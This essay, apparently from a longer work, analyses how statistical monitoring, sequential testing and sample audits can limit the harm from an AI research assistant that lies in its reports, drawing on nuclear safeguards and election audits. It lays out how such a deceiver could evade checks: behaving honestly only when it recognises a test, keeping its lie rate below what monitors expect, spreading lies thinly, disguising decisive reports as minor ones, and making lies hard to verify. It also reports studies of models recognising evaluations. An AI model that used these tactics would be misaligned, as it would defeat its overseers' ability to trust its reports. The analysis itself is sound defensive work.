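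Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 (10^(−4)) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10^(−3)) chance. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4, so the exponent becomes −2.25 for 10,000 requests and −1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce a dangerous answer about 2 percent of the time, although none of the first 1,000 had a chance above 0.1 percent.

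Across all the sample sizes the researchers tried, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72 percent of those from a simpler statistical model. The researchers did not test adversaries that adapt to the model's answers, so these accuracy figures do not apply to a deceiver that looks for the weakest check.

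Very small probabilities also take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

One way to reduce the sampling needed is to alter the model's activations so that harmful answers become more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 20 percent of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give it, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The estimate for the original is then 0.02 percent. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method works well only if the altered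 model fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model seldom tells the lies the original would tell, a small sample will probably miss them.

### A deceiver that recognises tests

All of these methods work only if the assistant behaves in tests as it would in real work. A deceiver has an obvious reason not to, and if it can tell the two apart, it can be honest in every test and lie afterwards, even if it doesn't wait for an especially important report.

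Clean tests are weaker evidence if the assistant can recognise even some of them as tests. Suppose it recognises a share t of the tests and never lies in those. Only N(1 − t) of the N tests could expose a lie, so a clean record puts its lie rate in real work below 3/(N(1 − t)). If t is 0.99, the number of clean tests required rises from three million to 300 million, and if t is 1, no number is enough.

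Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only under test. To show that the second kind of model is possible, he trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt clearly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. The demonstration does not show how often such behaviour arises without deliberate training.

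Current models can recognise many tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

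Whether models act differently when they suspect a test is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39 percent of the other hazardous episodes. But suspicion did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a test, but it decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid and did so.

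Developers can look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except on a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and a deceiver would have good reason to keep quiet.

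Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need evidence beyond a model's visible behaviour, such as information about its internal workings. The probes described earlier can provide some of this information, but they too can fail on unfamiliar lies. A company can also keep testing during deployment and update its risk estimate as results come in, so that at least some of the evidence comes from real use.

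The most developed way to make tests harder for a model to recognize is to build them from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next response. On three measures of test recognition, these simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real use, while conventional tests were much further away.

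The simulation predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for a form of deception in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system.

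Work with software tools is harder to imitate, because a simulated tool has to respond as the real one would. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, using the original code and past tool responses. A judge model that compared real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. A more capable deceiver might notice differences that the judge missed.

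Even perfectly realistic simulations can miss rare failures if there are too few of them. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. By the rule of three, a million clean conversations are still consistent with a total risk of up to 3 percent over 10,000 decisions. Replaying old conversations also cannot show what a model would do with powers that no earlier model had. For example, if the assistant is about to write its first report that decides a release, the company has no past cases of that kind to replay.

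## Can weak signals be added up over time?

The company can test the assistant before relying on it, then keep collecting evidence while the assistant works. One flag from a weak detector means little, because most flags fall on honest reports. But if the detector used to flag 10 reports in every 1,000 and now flags 20, something has probably changed. The company can look for such a change with a sequential test, which is updated after each observation and can be stopped at any time. Abraham Wald developed the first general theory of these tests in the 1940s, and election auditors now use them to decide when they have examined enough ballots.

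### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary 5 percent test raises an alarm if the number of flags is so far from its expected value that honest reports would produce a gap that large only 5 percent of the time. That rate holds for a single look at a time chosen in advance, but if the company repeats the test on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm grows. For normally distributed data and evenly spaced looks, it is 14 percent after five looks, 19 percent after ten and 37 percent after a hundred. The chance keeps rising towards 100 percent because a random total eventually strays far enough from its average to cross any fixed limit of this kind.

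Scientists have made this mistake for decades. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A company that tested an honest assistant every day at the 5 percent significance level would eventually accuse it of deception.

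### A bet that is fair under honesty

Newer tests avoid this problem by measuring evidence as an imaginary bettor's winnings. The bettor starts with $1 and bets that the assistant is lying. The company's monitor flags 1 percent of honest reports and 50 percent of lies. The bettor suspects about 2 percent of reports are lies, which would raise the share of reports flagged from 1 percent to 2 percent.

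After each report, the bettor's money is multiplied by the probability of the result if the suspicion is right, divided by its probability if the assistant is honest. A flag doubles the money, since 0.02/0.01 = 2. A report without a flag multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1 percent. If the assistant is honest, the average multiplier is:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

The bet is therefore fair under honesty, and no rule for when to stop can turn a series of fair bets into an expected profit. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching $1,000. If this happened with a probability above 1 in 1,000, the average final sum would be more than $1, which is impossible. So the chance that the money ever reaches $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. For any false-alarm limit α:

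P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. It applies to the whole series at once, so the company can check the money after each report and act as soon as it reaches the limit. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. The reports don't have to be independent, but the chance of a flag on an honest report must not exceed 1 percent, whatever happened before.

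The multiplier is a likelihood ratio, and Ramdas and colleagues explain that this choice makes the money grow fastest when the suspicion is correct. Wald's test uses the same ratio with two limits. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing a real change, the tester raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds about (1 − β)/α, accepts the hypothesis of honesty when it falls below about β/(1 − α), and collects more data when it is between the two. This suits a factory that must accept or reject a batch of goods. In *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, a study of nuclear inspections, Avenhaus (1982) argues that the test suits continuous monitoring less well, because the plant keeps running whether the inspector accepts honesty or is still undecided.

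### How many lies come before the alarm?

Suppose the assistant lies as often as the bettor suspects. The logarithm of the money then grows by this much per report, on average:

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039

To reach $1,000, it has to grow by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At 0.0039 per report, that takes about 1,800 reports. By then the assistant has told about 36 lies, and the monitor has flagged about 18 of them, along with about 18 honest reports. The wait varies a lot and exceeds 3,000 reports in more than a tenth of cases.

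Whether the alarm comes in time depends on K, the number of unflagged lies the assistant needs. If K is 100, the assistant has to write about 9,800 reports at this rate, and the alarm will almost certainly come first. If K is 10, it has to write only about 1,000 reports and will usually finish before the alarm. If K is 1, adding up flags does nothing to prevent the harm.

Adding up flags is also a poor substitute for investigating them. If the company could establish whether each flagged report was false, it would catch the assistant after about two lies and 100 reports, and would have investigated about one honest report. The sequential test is useful when individual flags are too expensive or difficult to resolve.

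The number of lies the assistant tells before the alarm depends on how often it lies. The table uses the same monitor and false-alarm limit, and assumes the bettor has guessed the share of lies correctly.

| Share of reports that are lies | Reports before the alarm | Lies told by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 5 | 5 |
| 10% | About 130 | 13 |
| 2% | About 1,800 | 36 |
| 0.2% | About 150,000 | 300 |

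An assistant that lies in 1 report in 500 can tell hundreds of lies before it is caught, while one that lies in every report is caught almost immediately.

A test can detect cheating sooner when the signals are stronger. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) uses a betting test to look for players who get computer help. None of 400 honest matches crossed the alarm limit. In one match that crossed it, two very surprising games supplied almost all the evidence. Each multiplied the bettor's money by about 18, while ordinary games slowly reduced the money. A cheater who avoided such surprising games would have been much harder to catch.

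### When the lying starts late

Wald's test is slower to catch an assistant that reports honestly for a long time before it starts lying. The bettor loses money while the assistant is honest, and after 5,000 honest reports the original $1 has shrunk to less than a millionth of a dollar. If the assistant then starts lying in 2 percent of its reports, the bettor first has to win back the losses, so the alarm takes about 5,800 more reports instead of the 1,800 it would take without those losses.

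In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for a change that begins partway through. It keeps a running score S, adds the logarithm of each new multiplier, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative:

new S = max(0, old S + ln(multiplier))

A long honest record therefore cannot build up a negative total that delays detection. With an alarm limit of 6.9, the company notices the change after about 1,600 reports on average, even if the assistant has been honest for years. But if the series never ends, a false alarm will eventually occur. Users of Page's test therefore state the average time between false alarms, which is several hundred thousand honest reports in this example.

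*SafeDream* (2026) applies Page's formula to conversations in which a user gradually leads a language model towards a harmful answer. The risk score of any one message is a weak and noisy signal. The method subtracts the average score of harmless conversations from each score and adds up the results, so a steady rise stands out from ordinary variation.

A deceiver could also exploit the bettor's guess about how often it lies. A bettor who expects a flagged share of 2 percent loses money on average if the actual share is below 1.44 percent. The assistant can therefore lie in 0.8 percent of its reports, or 40 out of 5,000 in a year, and probably never trigger an alarm.

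The remedy is to divide the $1 among several bettors with different suspicions. Their combined bet is still fair, so the same false-alarm limit holds, and whoever guesses best soon holds most of the money. With ten bettors, the best one starts with ten cents and has to multiply it by 10,000. In the 2 percent example, this adds about 600 reports to the wait.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a limit on harmful events when a monitor spreads its bets and permanently stops the system at an alarm. Over H decisions, the number of harmful events above the assumed normal rate stays below a bound that grows roughly as √H, whatever the attacker does. If the monitor instead makes a single fixed bet, the expected excess can grow in proportion to H.

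Singh also tested the two monitors on a simulated banking agent whose tools an attacker could tamper with. The attacker knew the monitor's rule and saw its current score. Over 24 tasks, the attacker caused an average of 12 security violations without a monitor, 4.7 with the fixed bet and 3.8 with the spread bets. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Part of the improvement came from stopping the agent, which completed about half as many tasks under the spread bets. The monitor also received confirmation of whether each task had ended in a violation. A company looking for lies has only flags, so it would need much longer.

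### Why thinly spread lies are hard to see

Chance variation in the number of flags hides small changes. In 5,000 honest reports, the monitor produces 50 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose the company counts the flags once, at the end of the year, and accepts a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Its limit is about 16 flags above the average. The assistant would have to tell about 33 lies for the average count to reach that limit, and the company would still notice only half the time.

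If p is the share of honest reports that get flagged, the standard deviation of the observed share over n reports is √(p(1 − p)/n). A constant shift is detectable only when it is a few times larger than this standard deviation. The smallest detectable shift therefore shrinks as 1/√n, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many reports.

More data lets the company detect a lower rate of lying, but it also lets more lies go unnoticed. Over 500,000 reports, the company can detect a share of lies one-tenth as large as it can over 5,000. That share amounts to about 335 lies instead of 33. If the assistant needs only 60 lies, they raise the number of flags by about four standard deviations over 5,000 reports, but by less than half of one over 500,000. An assistant that can wait can therefore hide a fixed number of lies among enough honest reports.

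Precise estimates require many trials even without a deceiver. Singh calculates that if a harmful event normally happens in 45 percent of trials, ruling out an increase of one percentage point takes about 22,900 trials on average. The study's evaluation of AI-controlled robots allotted 40 trials.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have studied this problem since the 1960s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert plutonium or enriched uranium from civilian plants to weapons. A country might take a large amount at once (abrupt diversion) or a little at a time (protracted diversion). The decisive amount, called the significant quantity, is roughly how much material a country would need before inspectors could no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

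Inspectors compare the material that should be in the plant with the material they find there. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the formula:

material balance = beginning inventory + transfers in − transfers out − ending inventory

With perfect measurements, the balance would be zero unless material was missing. Real measurements contain errors, so inspectors raise an alarm only if the balance exceeds about two or three standard deviations of the measurement error.

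At a large plant, that error can hide enough material for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the unexplained difference at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel is about 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput. A plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium, so the difference is 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. Cochran argues that a country with a plant ten times as large could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. This estimate covers only the accounts, but inspectors also use cameras and seals.

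Some measurement errors do not average out. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) simulates a plant with a random error of 1 percent in each measurement and a systematic error of 0.5 percent. Over 100 equal batches, the random error falls to 0.1 percent of the total, but a systematic error shared by all the batches stays at 0.5 percent. The amount that can go missing unnoticed then grows in proportion to throughput rather than to its square root.

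The company has a similar problem if it doesn't know exactly how often its monitor flags honest reports. Suppose the true rate is somewhere between 1 and 1.2 percent. Over 5,000 reports, the two ends of that range differ by ten flags, about as many as 20 lies would add. Collecting more reports wouldn't settle whether those flags came from lies.

### Speed or sensitivity

Inspectors can test the balance every month or once a year. Suppose the monthly measurement errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The annual balance adds up twelve errors, so its standard deviation is √12, or about 3.5 units. The table compares a monthly alarm set at 3 standard deviations with an annual alarm that has the same false-alarm chance, 1.6 percent a year.

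| Diversion | Chance that monthly tests detect it | Chance that the annual test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units in one month | 84% | 16% |
| 12 units, 1 in each month | 24% | 91% |

The monthly tests are better at finding a sudden theft, because the annual balance also includes the error from eleven other months. A slow theft shows little in any single month, so the annual test is better at finding it. The slow thief in this example takes three times as much as the sudden one, but the monthly tests still miss the theft about three quarters of the time.

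Avenhaus proves a more general result. A country that spreads a diversion over the year does best to take more in periods that contribute more to the uncertainty of the annual balance. Against that plan, the inspector's most sensitive test uses only the overall balance, not the inventories in between. An error in an intermediate inventory raises one period's balance and lowers the next by the same amount, so it cancels out over the year.

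The drawback is that the inspector has to wait until the end of the year. Cochran reports that the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month, because turning it into bomb parts may take only one to three weeks. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* concludes that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest, so it compares tests by how long they take to detect a protracted loss.

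Some inspectors proposed running many tests side by side, each designed for a different pattern of theft. Avenhaus reports that experts rejected this as impractical because they could no longer control the overall false-alarm rate. Dividing one bettor's money among the patterns would keep that rate under control, although each test would then need stronger evidence. The company could use this approach to look for both many lies told in a short period and a few lies at a time over a long one.

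More frequent measurements can help, but they may be easier to fool. In some plants, sensors in the tanks track the volume and density of the liquid every few seconds but do not measure plutonium directly. Burr, Hamada and colleagues point out that a thief could replace the stolen liquid with another of the right density and avoid an immediate alarm. An assistant that knows which features its monitor measures could likewise make its lies look normal on all those features.

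### Tests on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply anytime-valid tests to AI systems. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an auditor could notice that someone had altered a model. The researchers made ten altered versions of each of three language models by removing safety training to different degrees. The auditor gave the original and an altered version the same prompts, scored how toxic the answers were, and bet that the scores would differ. With a 5 percent false-alarm limit and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of a Llama model almost 80 percent of the time. When the model was unaltered, the test raised an alarm less than 5 percent of the time.

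These results concern a model that behaves differently across many prompts. An assistant that lies in 1 report in 500 would change the average far less, and the company may have no honest version to compare it with.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors AI agents at each step of a task. Another model scores each step, and the method learns from past tasks how the scores of successful and failed attempts differ. It stops an attempt when the evidence of failure is strong enough. Across six datasets and three agents, it detected more failures and controlled false alarms better than the alternatives tested.

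This method needs past cases whose outcomes are known, and with too few it never raises an alarm. By the paper's formula, which here matches the rule of three again, a company that wants 95 percent confidence in a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 successful attempts. Those attempts don't show how often the method catches a failure.

A sequential test may not be the best choice for a short task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a simple rule that raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, the simple rule was competitive at finding failures and raised its alarms earlier. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. A detector trained for one collection of harmful answers found nearly all of them, while a general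 detector found fewer than 80 percent on another collection. If lies consistently receive the same scores as honest reports, no method of adding up the scores will reveal them.

The false-alarm guarantee can also fail in practice. Han and Qu (*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, 2026) used a betting test to monitor software that corrected AI forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. With a 5 percent limit on false alarms, they expected at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data to produce an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial scores that met the test's assumptions, at most 1 run in 60 produced one.

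The guarantee failed because the test assumed the order of the scores carried no information. In practice, each score depended on earlier ones, and the software's adjustments affected later scores. When the researchers ran the whole system on artificial data with no underlying change, all 60 runs raised an alarm. Each alarm triggered a correction, and in one case the corrections made a brief forecasting error about twelve times worse.

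The company's reports could cause a similar problem. If the assistant spends a month on an unusually difficult project, the monitor may flag several honest reports for the same reason, and the bettor will count each flag as new evidence. Han and Qu recommend running the complete monitor on data known to be clean and publishing the number of alarms. To do this for the research assistant, the company would need a long series of reports it has already verified.

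There is still little direct evidence on deception. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes a betting test that adds up the scores of deception probes across a group of AI agents, but leaves building and testing it to future work. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops such tests for audits in which the auditor chooses each new case after seeing earlier results. These tests would let the company focus on the kinds of report that have looked most suspicious so far while still controlling the rate of false alarms.

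## What can checking a sample assure?

A sequential test collects weak evidence from every report. The company could instead pick some of the reports and check them thoroughly, for instance by repeating the experiments. Financial auditors, nuclear inspectors and election officials rely on this kind of sampling.

Suppose D of N reports are false and the company checks n reports chosen at random. The sample misses the first false report with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − n − 1 of the other N − 1 reports are unchecked, so the sample misses the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these D fractions gives the chance that the sample misses every false report. If D is small, each fraction is close to 1 − f, where f = n/N is the audit fraction, so the chance of finding at least one false report is about 1 − (1 − f)^D.

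With 10,000 reports and 1,000 checks, the company finds a single false report 10 percent of the time and at least one of thirty about 96 percent of the time. If the check recognises a false report only with probability d, fd replaces f:

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − fd)^D

If a check detects a false report with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of thirty false reports falls from 96 percent to 94 percent at d = 0.9 and 79 percent at d = 0.5. If all the checks miss the same kind of lie, those lies will escape even if the company checks every report.

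The length of the series matters if the assistant needs to tell a fixed number of lies. If thirty reports are false, a thousand checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them among 10,000 reports, but only a 26 percent chance among 100,000. To keep the same chance in a longer series, the company has to check the same share of the reports. If the share of false reports is fixed instead, a thousand checks have about the same chance of finding one in a series of any length.

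*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing a sample of AI companies' research by asking the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 random audits find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 5 percent, the same assurance takes 90 audits. For lower rates, Bodkin and colleagues recommend that auditors also look for signs of risk. By the same calculation, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would require about 4,600 audits.

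### How auditors sample money

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates company auditors in the United States. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor first sets a tolerable misstatement for each account. This is the largest error the account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. It corresponds to K, but is measured in money.

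The auditor then examines every item for which the risk of sampling is unacceptable, such as one whose error alone could reach the tolerable misstatement, and samples from the rest. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects a total of $60,000. The auditor adds the projected total to any errors found in the group checked in full and compares the sum with the tolerable misstatement.

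A sample that gives every item the same chance of selection can easily miss a large error in a single item. If an account has 1,000 items and one contains a $50,000 fraud, a sample of 60 includes it only 6 percent of the time. Auditors can avoid this by choosing items in proportion to their recorded value, which the PCAOB allows. The international standard, as adopted in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), covers this method in an appendix.

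Suppose an account is recorded at $1 million and the tolerable misstatement is $50,000. The auditor picks 60 of the million dollars at random and examines the item that contains each one. If the account is overstated by $50,000, each pick has at least a 5 percent chance of landing in an overstated item, whether the error is in one item or spread across a hundred. The chance that all 60 picks miss is at most 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent. If the auditor instead takes every 16,667th dollar from a random starting point, the sample is certain to include every item recorded at $16,667 or more. A $50,000 fraud in a single item would therefore be selected, although the auditor would still have to recognise it.

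Auditors also rely on other checks, and the PCAOB's standard includes a formula for combining them. Suppose a company's internal controls would miss half of all large errors, and the auditor's other tests would miss 30 percent of what remains. A sample that misses a third of the rest brings the overall risk to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33, or 5 percent. In the $1 million account, the auditor then needs 22 picks instead of 59. But this calculation treats the checks as independent. If a fraudster has found a way around both the controls and the other tests, the overall risk rises to 33 percent.

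Examining every transaction doesn't remove all risk either, because an auditor can look at a false document and fail to recognise that it is false. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk. As auditors used more software to analyse transactions, the PCAOB (2024) changed its rules to reduce the chance that they would approve accounts without enough evidence. An AI company that runs a monitor on every report has the same problem, because its detection rate may be low even though its audit fraction is 1.

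### How many containers to check

Nuclear inspectors also choose a sample according to how many false items a cheater would need. The IAEA (2022) gives this formula in its safeguards glossary:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Inspectors round n up. The formula comes from setting the chance of a miss, (1 − n/N)^D, equal to β. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the formula gives a sample at most three items larger than an exact calculation does.

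Suppose a store has 200 containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each. To get the significant quantity of 8 kilograms, a thief has to empty eight of them. Inspectors need to check 51 containers to have a 90 percent chance of including at least one emptied container. If each container held 8 kilograms, the thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 180 for the same chance.

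The formula uses the average amount in a container, which is a weakness if the amounts vary. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes all the material from as few containers as possible. If four of the 200 containers held 2 kilograms each, the thief could empty just those four. A sample of 51 would then include at least one of them only about 70 percent of the time. Likewise, a company that divides the harm it could tolerate by the harm from an average lie will overestimate K, because a deceiver can choose the most harmful lies.

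A thief can also take a little from many containers. Inspectors are then more likely to choose a container with missing material but less likely to notice the loss. Suppose the thief takes 80 grams from each of 100 containers. A sample of 51 would include about 25 of them, but if the instrument detects each loss only 2 percent of the time, the inspectors have about a 40 percent chance of catching the theft. Inspectors therefore divide their sample among several methods, some for finding empty containers and others for finding small losses. A company may similarly need a quick check for invented experiments and a more precise one for slightly exaggerated results.

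### Sampling until an election result is safe

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials let the sample size depend on what they find. They compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the voting machine's record of each one, and stop when the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Otherwise they continue until they have counted every ballot by hand. This stopping rule is a kind of sequential test. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

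In one worked example, voters cast 10,000 ballots and the reported winner leads by 4,000 votes to 3,500. The diluted margin is the lead divided by all ballots, here 500/10,000, or 5 percent. At a risk limit of 10 percent, the audit can stop after 96 ballots if the machine read all of them correctly.

The sample size of 96 depends on how many errors it would take to change the winner. The most damaging error gives the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up, which adds two votes to the lead. At least 250 of these errors are needed to erase a lead of 500, so K is 250, or 2.5 percent of the ballots. If 250 ballots had errors, the chance that a random sample of 96 included none of them would be 0.975^96, or 8.8 percent. The published rule is slightly stricter than necessary, since a sample of 91 would bring that chance just below 10 percent.

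Errors in the sample make the audit longer. If officials find one ballot for the runner-up that the machine counted for the winner, they need to check 140 more ballots. A smaller lead also requires a larger sample. With a lead of a single vote, the rule would require 48,000 draws from 10,000 ballots, so officials would have to count every ballot.

A small sample can confirm an election result when the lead is large. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 randomly chosen ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where voters cast 13.7 million, even without comparing each one with a machine record. So few are enough because the number of errors needed to change the result grows with the number of voters. By contrast, a deceiver who needs thirty lies among 5,000 reports may still need only thirty among 5 million.

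The officials also have to know which errors matter. *Doing More With Less* (2025) studies audits that count every mismatch between the paper and the machine record as if it could help change the outcome. This simplifies the calculation for some complicated voting systems, but the sample may have to be much larger if many of the mismatches are harmless. A company that can't distinguish dangerous false reports from trivial ones may likewise have to check many more reports.

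### Which items need a full check?

All three methods work because a cheater usually needs either many small errors or one large enough for the auditor to find in advance. Checking a sample can limit the total harm when harm adds up across items, but the auditor has to check any single item that could be decisive.

For the research assistant, suppose that one caught lie leads the company to stop the assistant and check all its work before any harm occurs. The chance that K lies all get through is then about (1 − fd)^K. To keep this at or below ε, the company needs an audit fraction of at least:

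f = (1 − ε^(1/K))/d

The table gives the share of reports it has to check for a total risk of 1 percent.

| Lies needed (K) | d = 1 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 37% | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 14% | 16% | 28% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 5% | 9% |

"Impossible" means that even checking every report would leave too much risk, so the company has to check decisive reports more thoroughly as well as more often.

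The sample also has to come from the right list. An auditor who samples recorded purchases can't find a purchase that the company left out, so the PCAOB suggests starting from later payments. The IAEA had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when some countries turned out to have nuclear material at places they had never declared. Similarly, if an assistant leaves a failed safety test out of its reports, the company could find the test by sampling from its computer logs, but not by sampling from the reports.

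Auditors who test a company's controls ordinarily count a sampled item as a failure if they can't check it, perhaps because a document is missing. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) likewise treats a missing ballot in the way least favourable to the reported outcome. If an AI company skipped reports whose experiments it couldn't repeat, the assistant could protect a lie by making it hard to check.

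### Where the comparison with AI breaks

An auditor usually knows an item's recorded value before checking it, and an asset recorded at $10,000 can't be overstated by more than that. A research report has no figure that limits the harm an error could do, and a result that looks minor may become decisive later. One false result can also make many later reports wrong, so the harm doesn't simply add up across reports.

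Reading a ballot is also much easier than judging a research claim. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct interpretation, but two experts may disagree about whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Lindeman and Stark also assume that officials have kept the paper records intact. Without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, they write, an audit "might be mere theater." A reviewer of the assistant's report may have to rely on data and logs that the assistant produced.

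Reviewers may be losing some of the knowledge they need. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that as the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects grew, people wrote fewer review comments per line. Fewer comments don't prove reviewers miss more, but a company shouldn't assume its detection rate stays the same as the volume of work rises.

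Timing also differs. Election officials can audit the ballots before the result becomes final, and auditors finish their sample before they give an opinion. But the assistant's colleagues may use its report the same afternoon, so if the company samples last month's reports, it may find a lie only after the lie has influenced a decision.

### Sorting reports by their stakes

A company can often make a reasonable guess at the stakes of a report. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions by AI agents, while people review actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect. If reviewers have too much to do, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

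Automated sorting can require little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at this task. Using a probe first and a model that requires more computation second worked better than using either alone with the same amount of computation.

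A deceiver may undermine this approach by influencing the sorting. In the opening case, suppose the company identifies 100 of the 5,000 reports as high-stakes, checks them all, and uses its other 900 checks on a random sample of the remaining 4,900. With a detection rate of 0.9, a decisive lie gets through 10 percent of the time in the first group and 83 percent of the time in the second. If the assistant can make a decisive report look minor one time in ten, the total risk rises from 10 to 17 percent. If it can always do so, the risk is 83 percent, slightly higher than without sorting.

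Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, developed a method that corrects some mistakes in choosing which AI decisions to check. Each decision comes with a confidence score. An expert checks every decision whose score is below a threshold and a small random share of the rest. An error found in a random check suggests that others have escaped checking, so the method raises the threshold sharply. When the expert finds an error below the threshold, the method lowers the threshold slightly. Over a long series with enough errors, the share of errors that escape stays close to a chosen target α, even if the scores are misleading.

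This guarantee may require many more checks if a deceiver can affect the scores. Gibbs and colleagues prove that if errors reach the highest score, no method that relies on the scores can be guaranteed to save more than a share α of the checks, where α is the share of errors allowed to escape. The company might then have to check 90 percent of all reports to ensure that at most 10 percent of errors escape, which is no better than choosing reports at random. The scores can still save a lot of work when nobody manipulates them.

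The guarantee is also weak when lies are rare. If experts check 5 percent of the high-scoring decisions, the formula gives no useful limit on the share of errors that go uncaught until the series contains more than 20 errors. The limit also doesn't account for how much harm each error does. Gibbs and colleagues assume the expert is always right, so their method cannot correct for lies the expert fails to recognise.

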